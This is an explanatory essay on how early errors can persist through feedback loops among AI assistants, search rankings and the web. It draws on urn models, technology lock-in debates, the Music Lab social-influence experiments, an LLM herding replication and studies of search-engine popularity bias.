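# Path dependence and the lock-in of early errors in knowledge that passes through AI

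## How an early error can persist in a system that copies itself

An AI assistant is a product such as ChatGPT or Gemini that answers questions with a language model, often after a web search. People publish its answers on websites, in articles and in reference works, and other assistants, or later versions of the same one, draw on those pages. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes part of its later input. Some feedback loops are path dependent, meaning that their outcome depends on the order of early events, so reruns from the same start can end differently. Some also lock in, meaning that a state persists even after better evidence or a better alternative is available. Economists used both ideas to explain why markets settle on one technology, and researchers who study citations and the web have used closely related ones. For knowledge, the question is whether a claim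 that arrived first can persist after people have found it to be wrong.

### From training to answer and back

A language model is a program that predicts which piece of text comes next. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Popularity affects this training because a claim on ten thousand pages supplies far more examples than a claim on one. Removing duplicate pages weakens the effect. Filtering out unreliable pages adds a quality signal, information about an item's accuracy or worth that does not come from its popularity.

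Training stops at some date, so many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. A retriever searches an index for pages that match the question, a ranker orders them, and the model writes an answer from the top few, usually with citations. Popularity again affects the answer wherever the ranker favors pages that already have many links or visits. Checking the passages against primary documents would provide a signal of quality. Another way to get one is exploration, which means deliberately showing little-tested items to learn how good they are.

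Someone then publishes the answer, with or without checking it. A search engine indexes the new page, which can then appear in results for similar questions and in the training data of later models. Two pages that derive from one mistaken source now look like independent evidence.

Assistants already draw on AI-written pages in this way. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then checked the text of the cited pages with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged about 16 percent of the distinct sources, with the highest proportion in answers about the environment. The assistants cited a fairly small set of web domains repeatedly and many others only rarely. The audit doesn't show how many of the flagged pages were wrong, or how many began as an assistant's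 answer rather than, say, a company's marketing text.

Ranking can raise the share of AI-written pages further. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions with known answers, collected ten web pages for each through Google, and added AI-written pages one at a time until each question had twenty of them. A small language model, told to act as a search-marketing specialist, wrote each added page by blending several of the originals. Once AI-written pages made up 67 percent of the pool, they filled about 80 percent of the top ten results, so an AI-written page was roughly twice as likely to appear there as an original. Accuracy barely changed, going from 68.2 to 67.7 percent with BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by matching words, and from 68.4 to 70.2 percent with a language model as the ranker. The added pages were correct more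 often than the originals (67 percent versus 52 percent), so their quality may explain part of their advantage in the rankings.

In a second experiment, the same researchers added pages with deliberately altered names and numbers. BM25 still gave these pages 19 percent of the top-ten places, while the language-model ranker let through fewer than one in a thousand. The model that composed the answers cited almost none of them under either ranker. A quality signal can therefore work inside the loop, at least against isolated falsehoods, but a mistake shared by most of the retrieved pages would be much harder to filter out this way. Yu and colleagues never fed an answer back into the pool, so they measured only one turn of the loop, not what accumulates over many.

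Some retrievers may favour AI-written text for reasons unrelated to popularity or accuracy. Dense retrievers match questions to pages by comparing numerical summaries of their meaning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews work by Dai and colleagues, who found that these systems favour AI-written passages over human-written ones with the same meaning. Wang and colleagues later suggested that the retrievers in effect treat more predictable text as more relevant. If so, a fluent copy could outrank its original.

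### Three claims that need different evidence

People who discuss such loops tend to conflate three claims: that popular items gain more popularity than others, that rerunning the process can produce a different result, and that a wrong answer can persist despite better evidence.

Inequality is the easiest to observe, but a lopsided distribution alone is weak evidence of feedback, since good pages would also collect more citations if every reader judged them independently. To establish feedback, a researcher needs counts over time showing that, among items of equal quality, those with more copies or citations go on to gain more.

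To test for path dependence, an experimenter can start several copies of a market or a website from the same state and see whether they end alike, and a programmer can do so with almost no effort. History can't be rerun, so the economic historian David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, requires evidence of two things for a single history. First, at some branching point there must have been several feasible paths, each stable enough that the system would not soon have drifted back to a common end. Second, whatever selected the actual path must have had little to do with the consequences that matter in hindsight.

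To establish lock-in of error, one needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on popularity, a date from which better evidence was available to the people or programs doing the copying, and a record of what they copied afterwards. The record has to run long enough to exclude ordinary delay. (Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" more broadly, for any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, as Formation Research defines it.)

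Path dependence and lock-in can occur without error. When cars first arrive on an island, chance may decide whether drivers settle on the left or the right side of the road, but neither side is a mistake. Error can also persist without path dependence. If every available source shares the same bias, every rerun of the process will end in the same wrong answer, whatever the order of events.

### An urn of correct and mistaken copies

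A simple probability model shows how much the first few copies of a claim can affect what follows. George Pólya and Florian Eggenberger introduced it in the 1920s, and *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) sets out the main results. An urn holds one ball for each copy of a claim, starting with one correct copy and one mistaken copy. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same kind. Each draw represents a writer creating a new page by copying an existing page chosen at random.

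The first draw is mistaken with probability 1/2. If it is, two of the three balls are now mistaken, so the second draw is mistaken with probability 2/3. Two mistaken draws in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two correct draws have the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Likewise, after 100 draws, every number of mistaken draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely. In the long run, the mistaken claim's share settles at a value that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Two runs that start identically may settle at 8 percent and 90 percent mistaken.

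An error that starts with more copies than the correct version is more likely to end in the majority. If the urn starts with three mistaken copies and one correct one, the final mistaken share *x* has the density 3*x*². The chance that it falls below one half is (1/2)³ = 0.125, so the mistake ends in the majority with probability 0.875. Chance matters less when the starting numbers are larger. Whether the urn starts at 3 to 1 or at 30 to 10, the average final share is 75 percent, but the standard deviation falls from 19 percentage points to 7. Larger numbers also make an error harder to correct. Two extra correct copies restore even odds at 3 to 1, while at 300 to 100 it takes 200. A mistake can therefore have the most effect in a data void, a question on which so few pages exist that any new page can determine the answer.

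The model so far ignores accuracy. Suppose instead that each correct copy is *q* times as likely to be copied as each mistaken one. For any *q* above 1, the correct claim's share tends to 1 from any start. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) extends this result to a wide class of urns. But the mistaken copies keep multiplying, and if *q* is only slightly above 1, a great many stay in circulation. Their growth can be estimated by treating every copy as reproducing independently in continuous time, at rate *q* if correct and rate 1 if mistaken, a method Pemantle describes for urns in general. After time *t* there are about e^(*qt*) correct copies and e^*t* mistaken ones, apart from random factors that depend mostly on the early draws. The number of mistaken copies therefore grows roughly as the number of correct copies raised to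 the power 1/*q*. When there are a million correct copies, there are very roughly 100,000 mistaken ones if *q* = 1.2 and about 1,000 if *q* = 2.

The long-run share of mistaken copies also depends on whether writers repair what they copy. Suppose a writer who draws a mistaken copy fixes it one time in ten, and a writer who draws a correct copy garbles it one time in a hundred. By Athreya and Karlin's theorem on urns of this kind, which Pemantle reproduces, the mistaken share then approaches 1/11, about 9 percent, whatever the starting share. Path dependence therefore disappears in the limit, but it does so slowly. At these rates, the number of copies has to grow about 550-fold to halve the influence of the starting share.

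All of these urns copy claims in proportion to their counts. A more general model raises each count to a power β, called the reinforcement exponent, before setting the chance that a claim is chosen next. A correct claim with *c* copies then has weight *q* × *c*^β, and a mistaken one with *m* copies has weight *m*^β. The kind of outcome depends on whether β is below or above 1.

| Exponent β | Long-run outcome | With *q* = 1.2 |
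|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both claims keep fixed shares, the same from any start | The mistaken claim keeps about 41 percent |
| 1 | The correct claim's share tends to 1 | Very roughly 100,000 mistaken copies beside a million correct ones |
| 2 | One claim takes all but a finite number of the copies; the start and chance decide which | At large counts, a mistaken lead of more than 1.2 to 1 almost certainly wins |

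When β is above 1, a lead reinforces itself and the worse option can win permanently. A theorem of Gottfried and Grosskinsky shows that, once the counts are large, the mistake overcomes the correct claim's quality advantage if *m*/*c* exceeds *q*^(1/(β − 1)). For *q* = 1.2, the threshold is 1.2 at β = 2 and 1.44 at β = 1.5, but about 6.2 at β = 1.1, so a mistake needs a large head start to win when feedback is only slightly above proportional. At small counts, chance decides the outcome. Starting from one copy of each with β = 2 and *q* = 1.2, their product formula gives a probability of about 22 percent that every later copy is mistaken.

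A sensible precaution can have a similar effect to an exponent above 1. An assistant might retrieve three pages at random and repeat whatever most of them state. If a share *x* of all pages is mistaken, the answer is mistaken with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³. A mistake on 60 percent of pages then appears in 65 percent of answers, and one on 25 percent of pages appears in only 16 percent. Pemantle uses this rule as an example and shows that if every answer becomes a new page, the urn ends up either all correct or all mistaken. Reading three pages therefore reinforces a correct majority as strongly as a mistaken one. Only measurement can determine the exponent for an actual assistant with its own ranker and checks.

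### Citations, links and competing technologies

In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied this kind of reasoning to scientific papers. He proposed that a paper's chance of receiving the next citation rises in proportion to the citations it already has, and he called this process cumulative advantage. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed the same rule for growing networks such as the web and named it preferential attachment. In their model, a page that joins when the network has 100 pages can expect to have ten times its original number of links by the time the network has 10,000, regardless of its content, while a page that joins at 2,500 can expect only twice as many. Both theories explain why some items gain more citations or links than others, but neither distinguishes correct items from incorrect ones, so explaining why errors survive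 requires a further argument.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how one technology's lead over another can become permanent. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. While the two have similar numbers of adopters, everyone follows their own taste, so the gap between them moves up or down by one at random. Once A is far enough ahead, everyone who arrives chooses A, including those who would have preferred B.

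Suppose B's natural supporters switch to A when A leads by 5, and A's natural supporters switch to B when B leads by 10. The standard gambler's ruin calculation then gives A a 10/15, or two-thirds, chance of taking the whole market. An observer who knew every adopter's preferences, but not the order of arrival, could give only those odds. If the technologies did not improve with adoption, nobody would switch and the market would split about evenly. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the later and better-known version, adds that the winning path need not be efficient and that standard taxes or subsidies will not easily change it.

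### Were the textbook cases errors?

Arthur's examples included the QWERTY keyboard, which David had made famous as an inferior standard that survived because typists learned it and manufacturers built it. In 1995 the economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that such stories merge three different situations. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second degree, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better at the time. Only the third degree involves a remediable error, in which people failed to take a better option even though it was feasible and the information to recognise it existed. They argue that the first two are common and make the third seem plausible, though it is rare.

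They support this with one of Arthur's own numerical examples. The first adopter gains 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice for everyone once more than thirty people adopt it. If adopters know these payoffs and expect a large market, they will choose B from the start. If nobody knows them, choosing A is at worst a second-degree regret. A third-degree error requires someone who knows that B is better but cannot profit from knowing it, and they argue that such a person usually can profit. They treat the two options as rival sites for firms and calculate that, with 100 firms expected, the owner of site B could afford 2,090 in inducements to early arrivals, compared with 1,450 for the owner of site A.

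They also dispute the historical claim that the videotape format VHS beat a superior rival, Sony's Betamax, through an early lead. By their account, Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived there in the summer of 1977 with a feature buyers wanted, four hours of recording time against Betamax's two, and outsold Betamax within months. They also cite their earlier work disputing the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard layout was much better than QWERTY.

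In reply, David (2000) argues in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that path dependence is a property of a process whose long-run outcome depends on its own history, and that a definition based on degrees of inefficiency misses this. *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, also by David, states that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. He uses "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a region, good or bad, that it cannot leave without an outside shock. He also thinks that the third degree, in which everyone would gain from a switch even after paying all the costs of arranging it, is nearly empty by construction. Rational people would already have switched, so such cases will be "as scarce as hens' teeth". But the costs of escape may result from the early choice, and a definition that subtracts them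 first leaves out part of the loss.

David's argument about definitions is the stronger one, but his critics are still right to ask for evidence. A keyboard or tape format that came first and lasted is not proof of an error unless someone shows that an alternative was better, and the evidence Liebowitz and Margolis collected on VHS suggests that its rival was not. David accepts that inefficiency needs more proof than path dependence does. He denies that the whole burden of proof falls on his side, however, because his critics have not shown that markets end up near the best outcome either.

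Factual errors should in one respect be easier to dislodge than technical standards such as keyboard layouts. A typist gains from using the layout that everyone else uses, but a false date is no more useful to an editor because it is widely repeated, and an editor who learns that it is false can usually correct it easily. However, the remedy on which Liebowitz and Margolis rely, an owner who profits by steering people to the better option, is usually missing because nobody owns the correct date. The difficulty is discovering, page by page, that a claim is false while a ranking continues to show it. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's distinction, a mistake that spread before anyone could have known better belongs to the second degree, and it counts as lock-in only from the point when a correction was available to those who kept copying it.

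## Music charts that started from the wrong ranking

A single history rarely shows whether an early accident decided its outcome, so David asks for separate evidence that other outcomes were feasible. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same small market many times. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of them American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In a later version, Salganik and Watts falsified the popularity chart partway through. That version is the closest test of an early error with human subjects.

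### One market in eight copies

The researchers chose bands so obscure that neither of two popular-music experts recognized any of them. Each participant saw a menu of bands and song titles, clicked on a song to hear it, rated it and could then download it. One participant in five entered an independent condition, where the menu gave no information about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero.

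Salganik and colleagues did this twice, with different displays. In the first experiment, 7,149 participants saw the songs in a grid whose order was random for each person, so the download count was the only sign of popularity. In the second, 7,192 participants saw the songs in a single column, sorted in the eight worlds from most to least downloaded. Each world had about 700 participants, and each independent condition had about 1,400.

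The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, the average difference in market share between two randomly chosen songs, scaled so that 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean that one song takes almost everything. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent condition. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues recalculated the figures from the original data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They found a coefficient of about 0.19 among people choosing alone. Visible counts raised it by 0.15 with the random grid and by 0.31 with the ranked list.

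The researchers measured unpredictability as the average gap in a song's market share between two worlds. If a song had 5 percent of downloads in one world and 1 percent in another, the gap was 4 points. They averaged these gaps over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. Groups of people who choose independently also differ a little by chance. To measure that difference, the researchers randomly split the independent participants into two halves, each the size of one world, and repeated the split a thousand times. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did, and the ranked list made them differ even more. The songs that did best in the independent condition never did very badly in any world, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

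Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether early choices or a song's appeal in the independent condition better predicted its popularity. With the random grid, appeal correlated at 0.74 with a song's share in the worlds, while the first 30 participants' choices correlated at only 0.32 with later participants' choices. With the ranked list, the correlations were 0.56 for appeal and 0.72 for the first 30. Thirty people make only about 40 downloads in total, too few to reveal much about 48 songs, so their choices probably became good predictors because the list moved their picks to the top.

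Someone who saw only one of these worlds could not have known that the others would differ. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, illustrate this with the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected. A fan can always say that it succeeded because it was what people wanted, and sales figures from a single history cannot refute this. Visible counts make that explanation more tempting, because people who follow one another agree more within their own world, and its hits then look inevitable afterwards. Comparing worlds shows that the hits have become harder to predict. The same article reports a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly adult participants, that gave similar results.

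### Turning the chart upside down

In Music Lab, every chart began empty, and songs gained their leads through real downloads. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts ran two worlds with true counts for an initial period, then inverted the charts that later participants saw. They swapped the most popular song's count and position with those of the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on.

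They reported that for most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs recovered in the long run. In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) review the follow-up experiments and note that the false chart also weakened the correlation between appeal and popularity and reduced total downloads. Downloads probably fell because participants sampled only three or four songs on average, and the false chart sent them to songs that fewer people wanted to keep.

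In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist van de Rijt reanalyzed the same data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. The inversion had created 24 swapped pairs, and in 20 of them it put the less appealing song ahead. In all 20, the false lead shrank during the rest of the experiment, and in most, participants downloaded the more appealing song more often. The largest swap was between the top song and the bottom one. The later half of participants downloaded the former top song more often, by 99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other.

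Both accounts can be true of the same downloads, because a chart adds new choices to old ones. Suppose the swap credits a weak song with 60 downloads and a strong one with 5, and later participants download the weak song 40 times and the strong one 60 times. Participants now choose the strong song more often, but it still trails on the chart, 100 to 65. Salganik and Watts ended the experiment before the totals caught up, so nobody knows whether all the better songs would have regained their places.

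### How a false lead shrinks

Suppose most people choosing alone would prefer B, but A has an accidental lead. According to Van de Rijt, that lead can lock in only if, at some point, the chance that the next person chooses A is at least as high as A's share of the choices so far. Influence alone does not meet this condition. In his example, 15 percent of people would choose A unprompted, but 95 percent of the early choices happen to be for A. If people weigh their own taste and the crowd's choices equally, the next ones choose A about 55 percent of the time. That is far above 15 percent but also far below 95, so A's share falls and the next people see a weaker signal. The urn model in the previous section is the borderline case, in which the chance of copying a claim exactly equals its share.

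Recovery takes longer after a larger false start. Under the equal-weight rule, the distance between A's share and 15 percent shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of choices. The total must grow about fivefold before A loses its majority, and 256-fold before its share falls to 20 percent. A loses its majority roughly 420 choices after a false start of 100 choices, and about 42,000 choices after one of 10,000.

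To watch a full recovery, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people online and asked them to make seven choices between two options, such as pieces of wallpaper, fictional election candidates or answers to a visual puzzle. In a control group, between 31 and 41 percent chose the less popular option, A. In the main group, the displayed counts began with 100 to 138 false votes for A and 7 to 9 for B. The first hundred participants chose A about half the time, the second hundred somewhat less often, and later ones consistently preferred B. All seven false leads disappeared. This group had nearly 3,500 participants and fewer than 150 starting votes per choice, which left ample room for correction.

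Van de Rijt also looked for recovery in the original Music Lab worlds, where nobody had falsified anything, by comparing the earlier and later halves of each world's downloads. With the random grid, the average correlation between a song's rank in a world and its rank in the independent condition rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half, about as high as in a sample of people choosing alone (0.79). With the ranked list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against 0.75 for people choosing alone. Van de Rijt describes both corrections as close to complete, which seems right for the grid but overstated for the list. In one ranked world, the correlation fell. In both halves, participants there downloaded song 31, which was not especially popular elsewhere, more often than song 25, the favorite in all seven other worlds.

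Van de Rijt disagrees with the original study partly about what to measure. The study's unpredictability score measures how much a song's share differs between worlds, and the scores had leveled off by the end. Van de Rijt accepts that influence can greatly exaggerate a hit's lead over the runner-up. He denies only that visible counts, by themselves, usually keep a worse option above a better one. For factual claims, the order matters most because an error does less harm in second place, though a reader who consults only one page can still find the error there.

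### False votes on a news site

Music Lab's participants knew they were in a study, whereas Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran the experiment in *Social Influence Bias* on a working social news site, where readers vote comments up or down. They gave randomly chosen comments an arbitrary first vote and compared their later ratings with those of untreated comments. Random selection meant that any difference had to come from the first vote rather than the quality of the comments. An arbitrary upvote made positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised the final score by 25 percent on average.

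False downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the experiment, that some people also voted down while others corrected the rating, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. Readers on the site already tended to vote up, which worked against false downvotes and reinforced false upvotes.

The result is compatible with van de Rijt's. In his experiment every choice of B reduced A's share, so participants eroded the false lead by following their own taste. A comment is scored separately, so the extra score remains unless readers who find it overrated vote against it. The 25 percent is also an average gain in score and doesn't measure how often a poor comment overtook a better one. A field experiment that van de Rijt reanalyzed has the same ambiguity. Crowdfunding projects that received four donations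 from the researchers went on to collect about eight times as many donations as projects that received none, yet the study found no difference in how many reached their funding goal.

### When people never see the alternative

Popularity affected which songs people listened to more than what they thought of them. An analysis of Music Lab by Krumme and colleagues, summarized in a review by Epstein and colleagues, found that the counts influenced which song a participant clicked on but not whether they downloaded it after listening. Antenore and colleagues later ran a version with only ten songs and found no effect of social influence. With so few songs, participants could try them all and didn't need a shortcut, but the researchers had also moved the experiment into a supervised laboratory, which may have made people more careful. A song's position on the page seems to matter even more than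 the count beside its title. Hogg and Lerman, in a study covered by the same review, estimated that position had twice the effect of social influence.

Van de Rijt tested restricted exposure directly in a further condition of his experiment. Each new participant could see only the options picked by two randomly chosen predecessors, real or invented. If both had picked A, the program recorded another choice of A without asking the participant. Let *s* be A's share of previous choices and *p* the proportion of participants who choose A when they can see both options. The next recorded choice is A with probability *s*² + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*p*, which is greater than *s* whenever *p* is above one half. At *s* = 93 percent, only about 13 percent of new participants see both options.

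In two of the seven cases, *p* did exceed one half. Among people who could choose, 54 percent took the worse election candidate and 55 percent the worse environmental proposal, compared with 40 and 31 percent in the control group. Van de Rijt counts both as lock-in. The margins are small and only 550 people took part in this condition, so a longer run might have ended differently. But the formula shows why restricted exposure is dangerous. Once slightly more than half of those who see both options choose the one with the false lead, that lead grows, and fewer and fewer people are in a position to reverse it. An AI assistant that reads only the top few search results is in a similar position to these participants.

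### Language models in the audience

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models in place of the teenagers. For each model they created 12,960 agents, separate runs of the model, each with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. Each agent received the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and chose which to recommend. As before, some agents got no counts, some got counts beside randomly ordered titles, and some got a list ranked by recommendations.

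The choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than independent appeal did for 12 of the 13 models with random order, and for all 13 with the ranked list. In the most extreme case, the small model Gemma 3 4B with a ranked list, later popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and 0.118 with independent appeal. Human choices had moved closer to independent appeal between the first and second halves in 15 of 16 worlds. The models' choices sometimes moved closer to it and sometimes further away, and with the ranked list the average change was close to zero.

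Some models did better than the human crowd. With the ranked list, the final correlation between popularity and independent appeal was 0.82 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.56 for the humans, so those models had less to correct. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark of ability also strayed less from their independent choices, so newer models may resist a false lead better. The comparison with humans is loose because people listened to recordings and chose how many to try. Agents of a single model also have similar tastes, so the first 30 agents' choices would predict the rest fairly well even without influence.

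### Songs have no correct answer

In all the music experiments, the better song is the one that more people choose when they cannot see others' choices. This benchmark is workable because it is independent of the chart, but it measures agreement rather than truth. If most people choosing alone share a misconception, a population that "corrects itself" in van de Rijt's sense returns to that misconception.

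A few of the experiments he reviews do have a correct answer. In Solomon Asch's studies in the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several actors unanimously give a wrong answer. They repeated the error 37 percent of the time, but only 9 percent when one other person had answered correctly. In a study by Goeree and colleagues, each participant privately saw one ball drawn from a hidden urn, then guessed which of two urns it was after seeing everyone's earlier guesses. When about 90 percent of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of participants also guessed wrong, so the wrong majority tended to shrink.

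The errors in both studies eroded because each person had evidence that didn't come from the crowd, either the lines on the card or the color of the ball. Music Lab's participants also had such evidence once they listened to a song. A writer who copies a date from a web page usually has no comparable evidence.

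## Web search engines and the pages that were already popular

For most of the web's history, a writer who copied a date from a web page had usually found the page through a search engine. In the early 2000s, computer scientists and political scientists worried, plausibly, that search would entrench whichever pages were already popular, which some of them called "googlearchy". Traffic data published in 2006 contradicted a 2004 model that had suggested good new pages might take decades to gain readers. The likely reason the model failed is also relevant to AI assistants, which build an answer from a few of the pages that a search returns.

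### How rank brings links

PageRank, the method on which Google built its ranking, treats a link to a page as a sign that someone finds the page worth reading. A link counts for more if the linking page has a high PageRank, and for less if that page links to many others. A page's score is the chance of finding a "random surfer" there, someone who follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. On average, the score rises roughly in proportion to the number of links pointing to the page.

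Ranking by links creates a feedback loop. A page with many links appears near the top of the results, so more people find it. Some of them run websites and link to it, which raises its rank again. *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment* (Frieze and colleagues, 2007) calls this a "virtuous circle of limelight". A new page starts without links, so few people see it, however accurate it is.

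Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, tested whether popular pages were gaining a larger lead. They copied 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared both times. The 20 percent of pages with the most links at the start received more than 70 percent of the new links, while the bottom 60 percent received almost none. This is weak evidence that search engines were responsible, because people who only follow links also find well-linked pages more easily. The pages just below the top 20 percent also grew faster than the top 20 percent, relative to the links they already had.

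### How long a good new page has to wait

Nobody could rerun the web without search engines, so Cho and Roy compared two theoretical versions of it. In both, a page's popularity *P* is the share of all web users who like it, and its quality *Q* is the share who would like it if they saw it. Any user is equally likely to make the next visit, so as a page becomes known, more of its visitors have seen it before and add nothing. If *v* is the number of visits per user in a unit of time, popularity grows at the rate

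d*P*/d*t* = *v*(*Q* − *P*).

In the random-surfer version, people find pages only by following links, and visits are proportional to popularity: *v* = *aP*, where *a* is a constant. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

*P*(*t*) = *Q* / (1 + (*Q*/*P*₀ − 1)e^(−*aQt*)),

where *P*₀ is the popularity at the start. Growth is slow at first, then rapid, and levels off at *Q*. Google's own audience grew in roughly this way between 1998 and 2003.

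In the search-dominant version, people find pages only through a search engine that lists them in order of popularity. Cho and Roy took from data that clicks on a result are inversely proportional to its rank to the power 3/2, and that a page's rank number is inversely proportional to its popularity *P* to the same power. Together these make visits proportional to *P*^(9/4). A page that 90 percent of users like then gets 140 times as many visits as one that 10 percent like, compared with 9 times as many when people follow links. The exponent 9/4 has the same role as the reinforcement exponent in the urn model, and it is far above 1.

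Cho and Roy modeled how a page gains popularity when people follow links and when they search, with the same total number of web visits in each case. Everyone would like the page, but only one user in 100 million likes it at the start. It became popular within 25 units of time when people followed links, and after 1,650 when they searched. At that ratio, a page that would take one year to become popular through links would take 66 years through search.

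This result depends heavily on the starting point. The table shows how long it takes for half of all users to like the page, calculated from Cho and Roy's equations with only the starting point changed.

| Users who like the page at the start | People only follow links | People only search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 18 | 1,650 |
| 1 in 10 million | 16 | 93 |
| 1 in 1 million | 14 | 5 |

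On a web with 500 million users, the first row describes a page that five people like, and the last row describes a page that 500 people like. The page in the last row becomes popular sooner through search than through links. The model therefore predicts that a page stays invisible for a very long time if fewer than a threshold number of people like it, and becomes popular almost at once if more do.

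The model also predicts a delay rather than lock-in, because every page eventually reaches its full popularity *Q*. The other pages in the model don't respond to a new page, so nothing can keep it unpopular permanently. A delay of decades would still leave an error uncorrected for most people who look it up. Cho and Roy called for a ranking that finds good pages early, and *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (2005), by Pandey, Roy and colleagues, proposed partly randomizing the results.

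### What the traffic data showed

If search engines entrench popular pages, heavily linked sites should receive more visits than their links alone would bring. Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* by examining how traffic rises with the number of links. If people only followed links, traffic would be proportional to the number of links, which means an exponent of 1. For search, the researchers re-estimated Cho and Roy's two regularities from a web crawl and seven million AltaVista queries, and got an exponent of about 1.8 instead of 9/4.

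They then collected data on 28,164 sites, most of them drawn at random and about 2,000 chosen for their heavy traffic. The link counts came from Yahoo and the traffic figures from Alexa, which recorded the sites that users of its browser toolbar visited. Traffic rose more slowly than links, in proportion to the number of links raised to a power of about 0.8 over much of the range, and flattened out among the most heavily linked sites.

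| | Exponent | Visits to a site with 100 times as many links |
|---|---|---|
| People only follow links | 1 | 100 times as many |
| People only search (Fortunato and colleagues' estimate) | 1.8 | About 4,000 times |
| People only search (Cho and Roy's estimate) | 2.25 | About 32,000 times |
| Observed | About 0.8 | About 40 times |

The gap between the observed exponent and the search predictions is too wide for ordinary measurement error to explain. The comparison between 0.8 and 1 is less secure. Toolbar users may not have been typical, and the researchers had to match the traffic of a whole site with the links to its main page. They also measured total traffic at one time, without separating out visits from search or tracking the growth of links, so it's unclear from the data how much of the evenness came from search. Fortunato and colleagues note that people may also have stopped linking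 to sites that were easy to find by searching.

### Many narrow questions

Their preferred explanation is that the entrenchment model left out what people search for. In the model, every search returns the whole web in the same order, but a real query returns only the pages that match it. Suppose a query matches one page in 10,000. About one of the 10,000 most popular pages on the web will match, and it will usually head the list whether it is the fifth most popular or the five-thousandth.

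Fortunato and colleagues worked this out by simulation. If each page has a chance *h* of matching a query, all pages down to global rank 1/*h* are about equally likely to get the click, and popularity matters only below that rank. The researchers then measured how many pages matched each of 200,000 real queries. The numbers ranged from one to tens of millions, and narrow queries were common. When they simulated 4.5 million queries with this mix of narrow and broad ones, the curve followed the observed traffic over four orders of magnitude, including the flattening at the top.

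The fit is impressive for such a simple model, but the model assumes that popular and obscure pages are equally likely to match a given query. It also explains less about errors than it may seem to. Narrow queries help a page on a neglected subject because it has few competitors, but a page that corrects a widespread mistake matches the same queries as the pages that repeat it and has to compete with them in the same list. Cho and Roy had suggested that their model could describe the pages returned for a single query, such as "XML". Even within such a list, Fortunato and colleagues estimate that the first result gets about three times as many clicks as the second and forty times as many as the tenth.

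### When clicks decide the order

Later theorists studied how one such list changes if the search engine orders it by past clicks. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) proves that the order eventually settles, but can settle in more than one way. An order can be final if the page in first place attracts the most clicks, the page in second place the next most, and so on.

Suppose a page gets three times as many clicks in first place as it would in second, and readers like page B twice as much as page A. If B is first, it gets six clicks for each one that A gets. But if A is first, A gets three clicks for every two that B gets, so A stays first. Van de Rijt found in his experiments that an accidental lead can shrink, but here A's lead shrinks only until A has 60 percent of the clicks. The worse page can stay first permanently because its rank depends on whether it has more clicks,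 not on how many more.

Popularity ranking can also favor a claim because few pages make it. In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) consider a list with two classes of page, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sources. Some readers want one class, some want the other, and the rest mostly click whatever is near the top. If only three of twenty sources lean left, left-leaning readers concentrate their clicks on those three, which rise to the top and then get the indifferent readers' clicks too. With seventeen left-leaning sources, the same readers' clicks would be spread too thinly to lift any of them.

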